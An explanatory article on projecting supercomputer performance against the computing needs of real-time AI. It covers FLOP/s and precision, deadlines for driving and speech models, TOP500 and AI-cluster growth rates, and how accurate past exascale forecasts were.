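# Projecting supercomputer performance against the computing needs of real-time AI

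## What does it mean to run an AI application in real time?

To project supercomputer performance against the needs of real-time AI, a forecaster measures how quickly the most powerful computers are getting faster, estimates how much computing an AI application needs to respond in time, and works out when the machines will be fast enough. The application might be a voice assistant, a car's driving system or, in an extreme case, a simulation of a human brain. Both the measurement and the estimate require care, because computer speeds are reported in several kinds of figures that can't be compared with one another, and the time allowed for a response is different in a car than in a conversation.

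### Measuring a supercomputer

High-performance computing (HPC) means computing on machines made of many processors that work together on one problem. The largest of these machines are supercomputers. Their speed is measured in FLOP/s, where a FLOP is one addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number a machine does per second. The fastest supercomputer on the public TOP500 ranking is LineShine, in Shenzhen, China. It has 13.8 million processor cores, each able to run its own stream of instructions, and a sustained speed of 2.198 exaflop/s (2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s), according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

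TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* page distinguishes between two FLOP/s figures, theoretical peak and measured speed. Theoretical peak is calculated on paper. A processor that runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second and can finish four operations per cycle has a peak of 6 billion FLOP/s. No program can exceed its processor's peak, and most fall well short of it. Measured speed comes from timing a real calculation, which for the TOP500 ranking is High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a very large system of linear equations. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reported that LineShine reached 2.198 exaflop/s on HPL, about 80 percent of its 2.736 exaflop/s peak.

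Precision changes the performance figure far more than the gap between peak and measured performance does. Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number, such as 64 in FP64, 16 in FP16, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. Using fewer bits makes rounding coarser, but it also means less data to move and simpler circuits, so the same chip performs more operations per second. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025) write in *HPL-MxP Benchmark* that scientific simulations need 64 bits for most of their data, while AI methods get the results they need at 32 bits and now often at fewer. The TOP500 ranking accepts only 64-bit arithmetic, so terms such as "exascale" (10^18 FLOP/s) and "zettascale" (10^21) mean FP64 unless someone names another format.

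Dongarra and Luszczek describe a benchmark, HPL-MxP, that shows how large the effect is. It does the heavy part of the Linpack calculation at low precision, then refines the rough answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit one. The score is the operation count of the ordinary 64-bit method divided by the total time taken. El Capitan, the fastest American machine, scores 16.7 exaflop/s on this test and 1.809 on standard HPL, a 9.2-fold difference. Dongarra and Luszczek warn that the mixed-precision score is not a traditional FLOP/s rate. It is also easy to inflate, because going from FP16 to FP8 roughly doubles the score for the same problem solved to the same accuracy, according to the technical note *HPL MxP*. When entrants began submitting FP8 results in late 2025, the organisers changed the rules to require at least FP16.

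The gap is much wider on AI hardware. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, rates one rack of its Vera Rubin system (72 chips) at 3.6 exaflop/s in a 4-bit format, which is more than LineShine's peak. At FP64 the same rack reaches 2.4 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is 10^15), less than a thousandth of LineShine's peak. At FP16, a common format for rating AI systems, it reaches 288 petaflop/s. The 4-bit figure is also "sparse", meaning it assumes the chip can skip a good share of the multiplications by zero. Putting a 4-bit AI rating and an HPL score on the same chart therefore introduces an error of up to three orders of magnitude.

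### Training has a schedule, inference has a deadline

AI models need computers for two different tasks, training and inference. Training passes enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs the finished model, which takes in a question and produces an answer one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often only part of a word.

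Real-time requirements apply to inference rather than training. During inference, a person or another system is waiting for each answer, and an answer that comes too late may be worth less, or nothing. Training can take months, and a slower machine delays the finished model without making it worse. In one of its projections, NVIDIA calculates how many chips are needed to train a model with 10 trillion weights on 100 trillion tokens within a month. A developer who could wait two months would need roughly half as many.

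### Deadlines, hard and soft

A computation runs in real time if it finishes each step before a deadline set by something outside the computer. The deadline may depend on how long a person will wait, when a machine needs its next command, or how fast a physical process happens. Shin and Ramanathan's *Real-Time Computing* (1994) gives the example of an air-defence system that has to destroy an incoming missile within 15 seconds of detecting it. Working backwards from that limit gives the system 0.2 seconds to identify the missile and 5 seconds to engage an interceptor.

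Running in real time means meeting deadlines, which is different from running fast. Shin and Ramanathan give an example of six tasks on two processors, where one task must finish by time 16 and another by time 31. One schedule completes all six tasks by time 26 but misses the deadline at 16. Another takes until time 31 and meets both deadlines. A real-time system needs the second schedule, even though it takes longer.

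Real-time deadlines can be hard, firm or soft, depending on what happens after a miss. Missing a hard deadline can be catastrophic. After a firm deadline, the result is useless, but the miss is not catastrophic. After a soft deadline, the result loses value as time passes. Antilock braking has a hard deadline because the car may spin if the computer does not act soon after a wheel locks.

AI driving models now face deadlines of this kind, and the large ones mostly miss them. Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available model with 10 billion weights, takes in camera video, writes out a short chain of reasoning and plans the car's path. In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured it at 717 milliseconds per decision on a single high-end graphics chip, which they call far too slow for safe driving. A car at 100 km/h covers about 20 metres in that time. The researchers cut the delay to 151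 milliseconds on the same chip, or about 4 metres of travel, partly by no longer reprocessing old video. About three quarters of the frames in each input had already gone through the model one step earlier. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists inference in under 50 milliseconds as an unmet requirement for safety-critical use.

A car usually keeps moving when its driving model is late. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) describes a driving agent in a simulator that requires a new command every 50 milliseconds. The agent takes 89 milliseconds, so it produces a new command at every other step and repeats the old one in between. Half the time, the simulated car is acting on a decision that leaves out the latest 50 to 100 milliseconds of camera data. The paper's solution is to have the large model update its representation of the scene less often, while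 a much smaller model issues a command at every step, in 32 milliseconds. The whole model therefore does not necessarily have to run within the deadline, as long as a command is ready in time.

Speech has a soft deadline, meaning that a late reply makes a conversation worse but does not cause a catastrophe. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, put the typical gap between human speakers at around 200 milliseconds. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper on medical voice agents, reports that when voice systems routinely take longer, people find them sluggish, interrupt them more or lose interest. The suitable delay also depends on what was said. After a remark that invites reflection, the human delays that Shamsaie and Modarressi fitted have a median of 1.9 seconds, and they criticise the eleven AI systems they tested for answering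 almost uniformly fast whatever the speaker wanted. A forecaster can reasonably use 200 milliseconds as the requirement for conversation, but it is one value from a wide range.

The language model gets only part of that time. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* divides the delay a caller hears into the time needed to detect that the caller has finished, complete the transcript, get the first words from the language model, start the synthetic voice, and play the sound. A faster supercomputer would shorten some of these steps but do little for the others.

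### Latency, throughput and the real-time factor

Latency and throughput help describe how close a system comes to real time. Latency is the time one request takes from start to finish, such as the 717 milliseconds above. Throughput is the total work a machine completes per second across all requests. Raising throughput can also raise latency. For example, a server that collects ten questions and answers them as a batch in 2 seconds has a throughput of five answers a second, but everyone waits at least 2 seconds. A server that takes one question at a time and answers it in half a second has a throughput of only two answers a second, but it meets a one-second deadline that the first server misses.

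The real-time factor is a system's computing time divided by the duration of the activity it simulates or the input it processes. If a computer needs 100 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, the factor is 100, and the simulation runs 100 times slower than real time. A program that needs 1.99 seconds to process 2 seconds of sound has a factor just under 1, so it can keep up with a live recording indefinitely. A factor below 1 does not guarantee a prompt reply, though. A transcription service that waits for the end of a ten-minute call and then needs five minutes to process it has a factor of 0.5, but its first word arrives five minutes after the call ends.

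### The forecasting question

A real-time application has to finish each step by a deadline, which sets a minimum computing speed. If a step takes W operations and has to finish within D seconds, the machine must deliver at least W/D usable FLOP/s to that one task. For example, if a step takes 10^15 operations (an illustrative number), the task needs 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s to meet a 200-millisecond deadline and 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s to meet a 50-millisecond deadline.

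The forecast then compares growth in the computing that machines supply with growth in the computing that the application requires. The application can run in real time from the date supply reaches the requirement, provided that both figures use the same precision.

Forecasters used to ask when any single computer would be able to run an AI with human-level ability in real time. That question matters somewhat less now that capable models answer at conversational speed. The speech model in *DuplexSLA* (2026) begins its reply after about 0.30 seconds, though this is not yet the norm, since it was the only system in its comparison to combine a delay of under a second with competitive accuracy. It now also matters how many copies can run at once, how fast each one answers, and at what cost. In the invented example, a machine with 10^18 usable FLOP/s could serve 200 tasks at the 200-millisecond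 deadline but only 50 at the stricter one, if the work divided perfectly.

The hardware market has moved the same way. The organisers of the TOP500, quoted in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), see growth shifting "from capability systems to capacity systems", that is, from machines for one enormous problem to machines for many jobs. NVIDIA promotes its new rack largely on throughput and price. It projects that the rack will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as an earlier generation, at a tenth of the cost per token.

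In either form, a projected date rests on four assumptions:

1. Peak speed is usable speed. LineShine reaches 80 percent of its peak on HPL, which suits supercomputers well. On HPCG, a benchmark closer to the data-heavy patterns of real applications, TOP500 lists it at 22 petaflop/s, about 1 percent of its HPL score.
2. The forecaster knows the requirement. Li and colleagues made the same driving model 4.7 times faster on the same chip, mainly with better software. Anyone who had taken the original running time as the requirement would have overestimated it badly.
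3. The forecaster knows how the requirement will grow. Applications change while the machines improve: AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, use up to 15 times as many tokens as traditional AI applications, by NVIDIA's figures.
4. The supply trend continues. The top ten of the November 2026 ranking were the same machines as in June, and only 27 new systems entered the list, the fewest since it began in 1993. ITPro attributes this to AI companies buying up the memory and other components. On that reading the growth has moved to machines that the ranking does not count, and a forecaster has to decide which machines the supply trend should include.

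## How fast has supercomputer performance grown?

The longest public record of supercomputer speed is the TOP500 list, which began in 1993 as a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, Germany. The organisers found it valuable to compare that list with a second one they compiled later that year, and a new edition has come out every June and November since.

Each machine's rank depends on its score on HPL, which has the machine solve n equations in n unknowns by Gaussian elimination, cancelling one unknown at a time. This takes about (2/3)n³ additions and multiplications at FP64, and the score is that number divided by the running time. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the list, give n as 37,647,359 for LineShine's run. That works out to 3.6 × 10^22 operations, which take about four and a half hours at LineShine's measured speed. The equations' coefficients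 alone fill about 11 petabytes (11 × 10^15 bytes) of memory.

### Growth since 1993

The No. 1 machine on the TOP500 list in June 1993 was a CM-5 with 1,024 processors at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It reached 59.7 gigaflop/s (59.7 × 10^9 FLOP/s). Dongarra (2021), one of the list's compilers, reports in his slides *HPC* that his own laptop reached 166 gigaflop/s, nearly three times as fast.

By June 2021 the No. 1 machine was Japan's Fugaku, at 442 petaflop/s, or 7.4 million times the CM-5's speed. Over the 28 years between the two machines, the top speed grew by an average factor of 1.76 a year, doubling about every 15 months. From June 2021 to June 2026 it rose by a factor of 5.0, to LineShine's 2.198 exaflop/s. That is an average factor of 1.38 a year, or a doubling about every 26 months. Over ten years, the earlier rate would give a roughly 280-fold increase and the later rate a 25-fold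 increase.

The same calculation works for the sum of all 500 scores and for the slowest machine on the list. The 1993 and 2021 figures below come from Dongarra's slides, and the 2026 figures from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

| Measure (HPL, FP64) | June 1993 | June 2021 | June 2026 | Growth per year, 1993–2021 | Growth per year, 2021–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 machine | 59.7 gigaflop/s | 442 petaflop/s | 2.198 exaflop/s | 1.76× | 1.38× |
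| Sum of all 500 | 1.17 teraflop/s | 2.8 exaflop/s | 18.74 exaflop/s | 1.69× | 1.46× |
| No. 500 machine | 422 megaflop/s | 1.52 petaflop/s | 2.66 petaflop/s | 1.71× | 1.12× |

All three measures grew at a similar pace until 2021 and then slowed, the entry level most. The sum slowed less because the largest machines accounted for a growing share of it. The top ten supplied 38 percent of the total in June 2021 and 53 percent in June 2026.

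A growth rate calculated from two endpoints is sensitive to the choice of endpoints, especially over only five years. Without LineShine, El Capitan would still have led in June 2026 with 1.809 exaflop/s, and the recent rate would be 1.33 instead of 1.38. The endpoints also depend on which owners choose to submit scores. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) lists China's national laboratories among those that boycott the ranking. Dongarra's slides from 2021 record a Chinese claim that the country would reach an exaflop/s that year, but no Chinese exascale machine entered the list until LineShine. The true top speed may therefore have risen earlier than the list shows.

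*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites a much lower long-run rate, from an analysis by Benhari and colleagues in which the No. 1 machine's performance grew by a factor of 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023. This is hard to reconcile with the list itself. At that rate, the CM-5's 1993 speed would have grown to about 2 petaflop/s by 2021, but Fugaku was more than 200 times faster than that. The figure is close to the rate of the past five years but appears too low to use for the whole period.

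### Three benchmarks, three growth rates

HPL suits supercomputers because elimination on a full table of coefficients reuses each number many times after the processor fetches it from memory. The TOP500 organisers also publish results for HPL-MxP and HPCG. LineShine scored 2.198 exaflop/s on HPL, 7.92 on HPL-MxP and 0.022 on HPCG, a 360-fold difference between the highest and lowest scores.

HPL-MxP runs the elimination at 16 bits, then up to 50 rounds of correction at 64 bits, according to Dongarra's slides, which use the benchmark's older name, HPL-AI. The work of elimination grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, while the work of each correction grows only with the square. With millions of unknowns, nearly all the arithmetic therefore runs at low precision.

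A machine gains more speed on HPL-MxP if its chips have special circuits for low-precision arithmetic. LineShine, which uses only general-purpose processors, is 3.6 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL, and it drops to fourth place behind the American machines El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier. CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from NVIDIA's AI chips, is 24.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL. It ranks 21st on HPL with 0.135 exaflop/s and seventh on HPL-MxP with 3.3 exaflop/s. LineShine is therefore 16 times as fast as CHIE-4 on HPL but 2.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP.

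HPCG resembles the calculations engineers use for problems such as heat flow through a solid. It divides a block of space into a three-dimensional grid, and the equation for each point involves only that point and its 26 immediate neighbours. Almost all the coefficients are zero, so the program stores only the nonzero ones. Each processor does little arithmetic on each number before it needs the next one from memory, and at the edge of its region it needs numbers from another processor. The score therefore depends far more on memory and the network than on peak speed.

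Each of LineShine's 45,360 processors can move about 4 terabytes per second to and from its fastest memory, according to Dongarra (2026). That adds up to about 180 petabytes per second for the whole machine, compared with 163 for Fugaku. LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku on HPL but only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG, which is much closer to the ratio of their memory speeds, about 1.1.

The choice of benchmark changes the growth rate as well as the score:

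| Benchmark | What limits the score | Best score, June 2021 | Best score, June 2026 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPL | FP64 arithmetic | 0.442 exaflop/s (Fugaku) | 2.198 exaflop/s (LineShine) | 1.38× |
| HPL-MxP | Low-precision arithmetic | 2.0 exaflop/s (Fugaku) | 16.7 exaflop/s (El Capitan) | 1.53× |
| HPCG | Memory and network | 0.016 exaflop/s (Fugaku) | 0.022 exaflop/s (LineShine) | 1.07× |

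The best HPCG score rose by only 38 percent in five years. HPL-MxP is probably the closest guide to AI arithmetic, since AI models also run at low precision. But none of these benchmarks runs a neural network, and the performance of an application that spends most of its time waiting for memory may have grown at closer to the HPCG rate.

### The November 2026 list

The latest list shows a further slowdown. Tom's Hardware reports that the sum of all 500 scores reached 19.57 exaflop/s, up 4.4 percent in six months. At the average pace since 2021, it would have risen about 21 percent. The sum rose 25 percent in the previous six months, from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflop/s, but LineShine alone accounts for more than half of that increase. A single large machine can therefore make growth look unusually fast in one half-year and slow in the next.

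The drop in new machines is harder to dismiss. The November 2026 list had 27, down from 45 a year earlier and a record low "by a wide margin" (TOP500, 2026). The fastest of them, South Korea's Hanggang, entered in 12th place with 342.6 petaflop/s. Even so, the score needed to enter the list rose 7.3 percent to 2.857 petaflop/s, and the score of the 50th machine rose 12 percent.

The organisers, quoted in ITPro, blame AI companies' demand for components rather than slower technical progress. They expect the top of the list to change again when the next generation of large systems is ready.

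This explanation fits the sudden drop in new entries, and the AI chip figures below support it, but it fits the longer slowdown less well. The entry level grew by a factor of only 1.12 a year over the five years before the November list, and that period includes years when AI companies were buying far fewer chips than now. The diversion of hardware has probably deepened a slowdown that was already under way. Machines at AI sites can still appear on the list. Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud system of NVIDIA H100 chips, ranks seventh, but most owners of large AI sites don't submit HPL scores.

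### Supercomputers built for AI

To measure growth beyond the TOP500 list, Pilz and colleagues built a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. Each system had to be on a single campus, contain chips suited to training large AI models, and start up with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. The researchers gathered most entries from company announcements, TOP500 submissions and a database of notable AI models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI.

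They narrowed the set to 389 systems that they were confident had operated, then picked the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest at FP16 when they started up. They fitted an exponential trend, which assumes constant yearly growth, to those 57 systems. Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (90 percent confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7), doubling about every nine months.

More chips and better chips contributed about equally to the increase. The number of chips per system and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, which together gives about 2.5. In January 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had the most chips of any leading system, with 27,648. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus had the most, with 200,000. AI chips in general improved more slowly, by a factor of about 1.38 a year at FP16. Pilz and colleagues think the chips in leading systems improved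 faster because the owners bought the best ones available.

Performance also grew faster in the leading company systems, at 2.7 times a year, than in the leading government and university systems, at 1.9 times. Pilz and colleagues attribute the wider gap between AI machines and traditional supercomputers to investment and chip design. Governments paid for most of the machines on the TOP500 list, and their budgets rose slowly, while companies increased their spending quickly. AI chips also specialise in matrix multiplication, which lets designers speed them up faster than general-purpose processors.

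Part of the gap between 2.5 and 1.38 comes from how each study measures performance. Pilz and colleagues add up the advertised peak of every chip at FP16, whereas the TOP500 times a real FP64 calculation, HPL. Their trend therefore includes gains from circuits that don't raise an HPL score. When they count the best speed a system offers at 32, 16 or 8 bits, growth in the leading company systems rises to about 3.0 times a year.

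The performance record has also grown more slowly than the trend. Colossus had over 50 times Summit's FP16 performance, and a 50- to 60-fold rise in a little over six years is about 1.9 times a year. (A footnote in the paper gives Summit a figure ten times too high. Dongarra puts its FP16 peak at 3.3 exaflop/s, which agrees with the "over 50 times" in the main text.) Summit was unusually large for its time, so growth measured from it is slower than growth among typical systems entering the top ten. Pilz and colleagues also found several systems from 2017 and 2018 well above their trend line. They excluded these systems from the fit, and could not tell whether they really were the largest of the period or whether the data missed others.

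The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's and none of Apple's, and it probably covers governments better than companies. Pilz and colleagues caution that adding a single system could noticeably shift the distribution. The finding that companies pulled ahead of governments seems reliable, because it appears across the whole dataset and the missing machines belong mostly to companies. The rate of 2.5 is less certain than its narrow interval suggests, because the interval reflects scatter among the systems in the dataset and doesn't account for those outside it.

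Newer data show the record rising faster. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing about 3.3-fold a year. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak 8-bit speed of one NVIDIA H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Colossus held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Its successor, Colossus 2, has an estimated 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). But two years is a short period, and a few very large projects determine the result.

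### All AI chips together

The performance of the largest machine matters for a task that needs a whole supercomputer, such as simulating a brain. The combined computing power of all AI chips is a better measure of how many copies of a model can run at once. Epoch AI estimates this total from chip makers' financial reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage. Its published growth rates differ because some describe new sales and others describe all chips sold so far.

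The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023, when the first wave of demand after ChatGPT arrived. Epoch AI estimates that total installed capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. In the latest year, 8-bit computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026).

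After a surge in sales, the total stock of computing power grows faster than sales do for several years, because it started small. Suppose chip makers sell 1 unit of computing power in the first year and 6 in the second, and sales then grow 2.5 times a year, to 15, 37.5 and 94 units. The running total goes from 1 to 7, 22, 59.5 and 153, so it grows 7-fold, then 3.1-fold, 2.7-fold and 2.6-fold, approaching 2.5. The real figures follow this pattern. In 2025 the world's stock of AI computing tripled while new installations grew 2.7 times, according to Epoch AI. The 3.3 average includes the surge of 2023, so a forecaster who starts from the end of 2026 should use something closer to 2.5.

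That rate could fall further. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Rubin, shows up in sales figures.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes several weaknesses that all these estimates share. They rely on each chip's paper specifications, and most of the 90 percent intervals span a factor of about two. They include chips that companies have received but may not have switched on, and they do not subtract retired chips. An error that stays proportional to the total would not change the growth rate. Retirements would change it, but Epoch AI expects their effect to be small because chips shipped in the past two years make up most of the total.

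AI chip capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, while the combined performance of the TOP500 supercomputers rose by about 30 percent between November 2025 and November 2026. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### What "zettascale" means for an AI cluster

Zettascale machines already exist by the ratings common in the AI industry. Colossus had a peak of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s at FP16 from 200,000 chips, or about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. Peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves, so the 1.5 million H100-equivalents of Colossus 2 have a combined peak of roughly 3 × 10^21 operations per second at 8 bits, or three zettaflop/s. The fastest machine on the TOP500 list would have to be about 450 times faster to reach one zettaflop/s.

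The two figures differ in precision, and one is a peak while the other is a timed result. The effect of precision on peak speed depends on the type of chip. Fugaku uses general-purpose processors, and its peak doubles each time precision is halved, from 488 petaflop/s at 64 bits to 977 at 32 bits and 1,950 at 16 bits. Summit's peak rises from 200 petaflop/s at 64 bits to 3,300 at 16 bits because its NVIDIA chips have extra circuits for low-precision matrix multiplication. Summit's 16-bit peak exceeded an exaflop/s years before any system reached that speed on HPL.

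Dongarra's slides give planning targets for 2030 of 50 exaflop/s at FP64 and more than 1,000 exaflop/s at FP16. A computer that met both would be zettascale by the AI rating, which uses FP16, but one-twentieth of zettascale by the TOP500 rating, which uses FP64.

Newer AI chips widen the gap. The Vera Rubin rack's FP16 peak is 288 petaflop/s, 120 times its FP64 peak. A cluster with one zettaflop/s at FP16 would need about 3,500 of these racks and have an FP64 peak of about 8 exaflop/s, three times LineShine's. Using NVIDIA's sparse 4-bit rating of 3.6 exaflop/s per rack, a cluster would need only 278 racks to be called zettascale. Its FP64 peak would be 0.67 exaflop/s, and even a perfect HPL run would place it sixth on the TOP500.

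## How is a growth trend turned into a date, and how accurate have the dates been?

A forecaster turns a growth rate into a date by assuming that the rate will hold and calculating when machines will reach the speed an application needs. The calculation is simple, but its reliability is harder to judge. Supercomputing offers an unusually good test, because engineers spent years publishing dates for the first exaflop/s machine, and those dates can now be checked because that machine has been built.

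### From a line to a date

Speed that grows by the same factor every year follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the speed by ten. Forecasters plot each year's best speed on this scale and fit a line, usually by minimizing the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. If the line rises by b powers of ten a year, the annual growth factor is g = 10^b. For example, a slope of 0.25 means that speed multiplies by about 1.78 each year.

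Let P be the speed available today and R the speed the application requires, and let gP and gR be their annual growth factors. After t years the machines offer P × gP^t and the application needs R × gR^t. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the wait in years:

t = ln(R/P) / (ln gP − ln gR)

The numerator measures the gap and the denominator measures how fast it closes. If the requirement stays fixed, gR is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the denominator depends only on how fast the machines improve. If the requirement grows at least as fast as the machines, they never reach it, however small the gap is today.

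Going from LineShine's 2.198 exaflop/s to one zettaflop/s requires a 455-fold increase. The table counts from November 2026, when LineShine still led the ranking. It uses the two growth rates of the No. 1 machine and, as a fast case, the growth factor of 2.5 that Pilz and colleagues measured for AI supercomputers.

| Growth of the machines per year | Wait if the requirement stays at one zettaflop/s | Wait if the requirement grows 1.5× a year |
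|---|---|---|
| 1.38× | 19 years (about 2046) | Never |
| 1.76× | 10.8 years (2037) | 38 years (2065) |
| 2.5× | 6.7 years (2033) | 12 years (2038) |

These dates illustrate how sensitive the method is and are not forecasts. The 2.5-fold growth rate describes peak FP16 speed, so applying it to an FP64 score is a deliberate simplification. A growing requirement is the greater danger, as the right-hand column shows. When machines get 1.76 times faster each year, a requirement that grows 1.5-fold a year offsets most of that progress and more than triples the wait. The fastest machines catch up after 12 years, but by then the application needs about 130 zettaflop/s instead of one.

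### How wrong a trend line can be

A fitted line gives a single date with no margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out this margin in *How predictable is technological progress?* by treating progress as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock.

In a random walk with drift, the loss from a bad year is permanent, because the next year's growth starts from the lower level. When a line is fitted instead, the next point is expected to be back near the line. The best estimate of the drift is the total change divided by the number of years, so it depends only on the first and last points. The random walk forecast starts from the latest value instead of from the fitted line.

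For a forecast t years ahead based on m past yearly changes, the average squared error, measured in units of the yearly shocks' variance, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m)

and the typical error is the square root of this. The t inside the bracket comes from shocks that have yet to happen, which would accumulate even if the forecaster knew the true drift. The t²/m comes from misjudging the drift, a mistake that grows with every year of extrapolation. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate the size of the shocks from the same short record. It is close to 1 for a long history and equals 2 when m is 5.

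Suppose the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.3 in natural logarithms. This assumed value is in the middle of the range Farmer and Lafond found for the costs of transistors, memory chips and hard drives (0.24 to 0.38). A forecaster using 28 years of data to look 10.8 years ahead should then expect to be off by a factor of about 3.3 in speed, or two years in the date if growth is 1.76-fold a year. A forecaster using five years of data to look 19 years ahead should expect to be off by a factor of nearly 60 in speed, or 13 years either way if growth is 1.38-fold a year. The table's date of 2046 therefore provides very little information by itself.

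Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. Starting from a past year, they used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead, then compared the forecasts with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts across 53 technologies, from chemicals to electronics. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but a typical error was about 1.4 times as large as predicted. They attribute the excess to shocks that partly carry over from one year to the next, and a version of the model with one added parameter for this matched the errors well. At long horizons, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although for horizons up to 11 years they could not distinguish this from chance.

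There are two reasons to treat the margins as minimums for supercomputers. First, Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because the improvement was not statistically significant over the whole record, and a forecaster could not have known in advance which ones to drop. Second, their data are mostly unit costs, but the speed of the largest machine also depends on how much somebody is willing to spend, and government spending can change much faster than the cost of a transistor.

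Another approach, Wright's law, predicts progress from the total number of units manufactured so far instead of from time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that it forecast only slightly better than a plain time trend, and that when one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that a date is right.

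### The exascale forecasts

Few long-range forecasts about computing are old enough to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts as a weakness of attempts to predict when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work. The exascale forecasts can be checked, because Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reached 1.102 exaflop/s on HPL in June 2022, becoming the first machine on the TOP500 list to pass one exaflop/s.

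The earliest date, 2015, was a target set in advance. In 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, commissioned a study of what a thousandfold increase in computing by that year would take. The engineers who examined the target rejected it. *Extreme Scale Computing Studies* (Richards and Campbell, 2010) summarises their finding that commercial technology was not on course to meet the challenges of power, reliability, memory and running huge numbers of operations in parallel.

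The next date was 2018. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing*, the report of a December 2009 workshop, set a goal of exascale computers by that year. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges*, a 2010 paper, adopted three constraints for discussion: delivery in 2018, a price under $200 million and power below 20 megawatts.

The spacing of earlier milestones made 2018 look like a reasonable date for the first exaflop/s machine. Watson (2011), in *Challenges of Exascale Computing*, a talk from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, dated the first gigaflop/s machine to 1985, the first teraflop/s machine to 1997 and the first petaflop/s machine to 2008, which gives gaps of 12 and 11 years. A roadmap chart by Intel's Shekhar Borkar, in *Exascale Computing* (2013), shows gaps of 12, 11 and 10 years, and 10 years from 2008 is 2018. Watson was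 more cautious and hoped for around 2020.

The crossing formula also runs backwards, from a date to the growth it requires. Starting from the first petaflop/s machine in 2008, the published dates required the following:

| Date for the first exaflop/s machine | Where it comes from | Growth required per year from 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DARPA's target | 2.7× |
| 2018 | U.S. Department of Energy workshop | 2.0× |
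| About 2020 | Watson | 1.8× |
| 2022 | Frontier's actual arrival | 1.6× |

Kogge and Resnick (2014), in *Yearly Update*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, found that the average speed of the top ten machines had grown about 1.8-fold a year. The dates of 2015 and 2018 therefore both required machines to improve faster than they had been. Extending the 1.8-fold trend from 2008 would have given early 2020, about two years too soon. That is a small error for a 12-year forecast, and much smaller than the errors in the official targets.

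Some experts erred in the other direction. Peter Kogge, who led the DARPA study, wrote in *The Tops in Flops* (2011) that an exaflop/s machine might not be possible "anytime in the foreseeable future". One was built 11 years later. Kogge's reasoning began with energy. Arithmetic was coming to need little of it, but each operation also moves almost 200 bits in and out of memory, which takes far more energy than the arithmetic. The study group's best design, with 583 racks of specially designed chips, still needed 67 megawatts against a limit of 20, and a later study put the real figure nearer 500.

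The group's 2008 report considered systems of fast general-purpose processors and systems of many slow, simple ones, but left out hybrids, which pair ordinary processors with accelerators such as graphics chips. Kogge and Resnick explain that hybrids emerged with the Roadrunner supercomputer and the later spread of graphics chips into general computing. All three American exascale machines are hybrids. When Kogge and Resnick checked the 2008 projections against machines built up to 2012, the energy per operation fell within the projected range, and they judged that the model was holding up fairly well. A careful engineering model can be right about the designs it covers and still give a poor date if someone builds a different design.

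Horst Simon, deputy director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and an editor of the TOP500, doubted the dates for a different reason. In TOP500's 2013 interview *No Exascale for You!*, he said it was wrong to extend the trend of the past 20 years by another ten or twelve. He argued that the recent gains in energy efficiency came from switching to accelerators and simpler cores, which a designer can do only once. He had bet Thomas Lippert, head of the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany, $2,000 (or €2,000) that no machine on the list would exceed an exaflop/s by November 2019.

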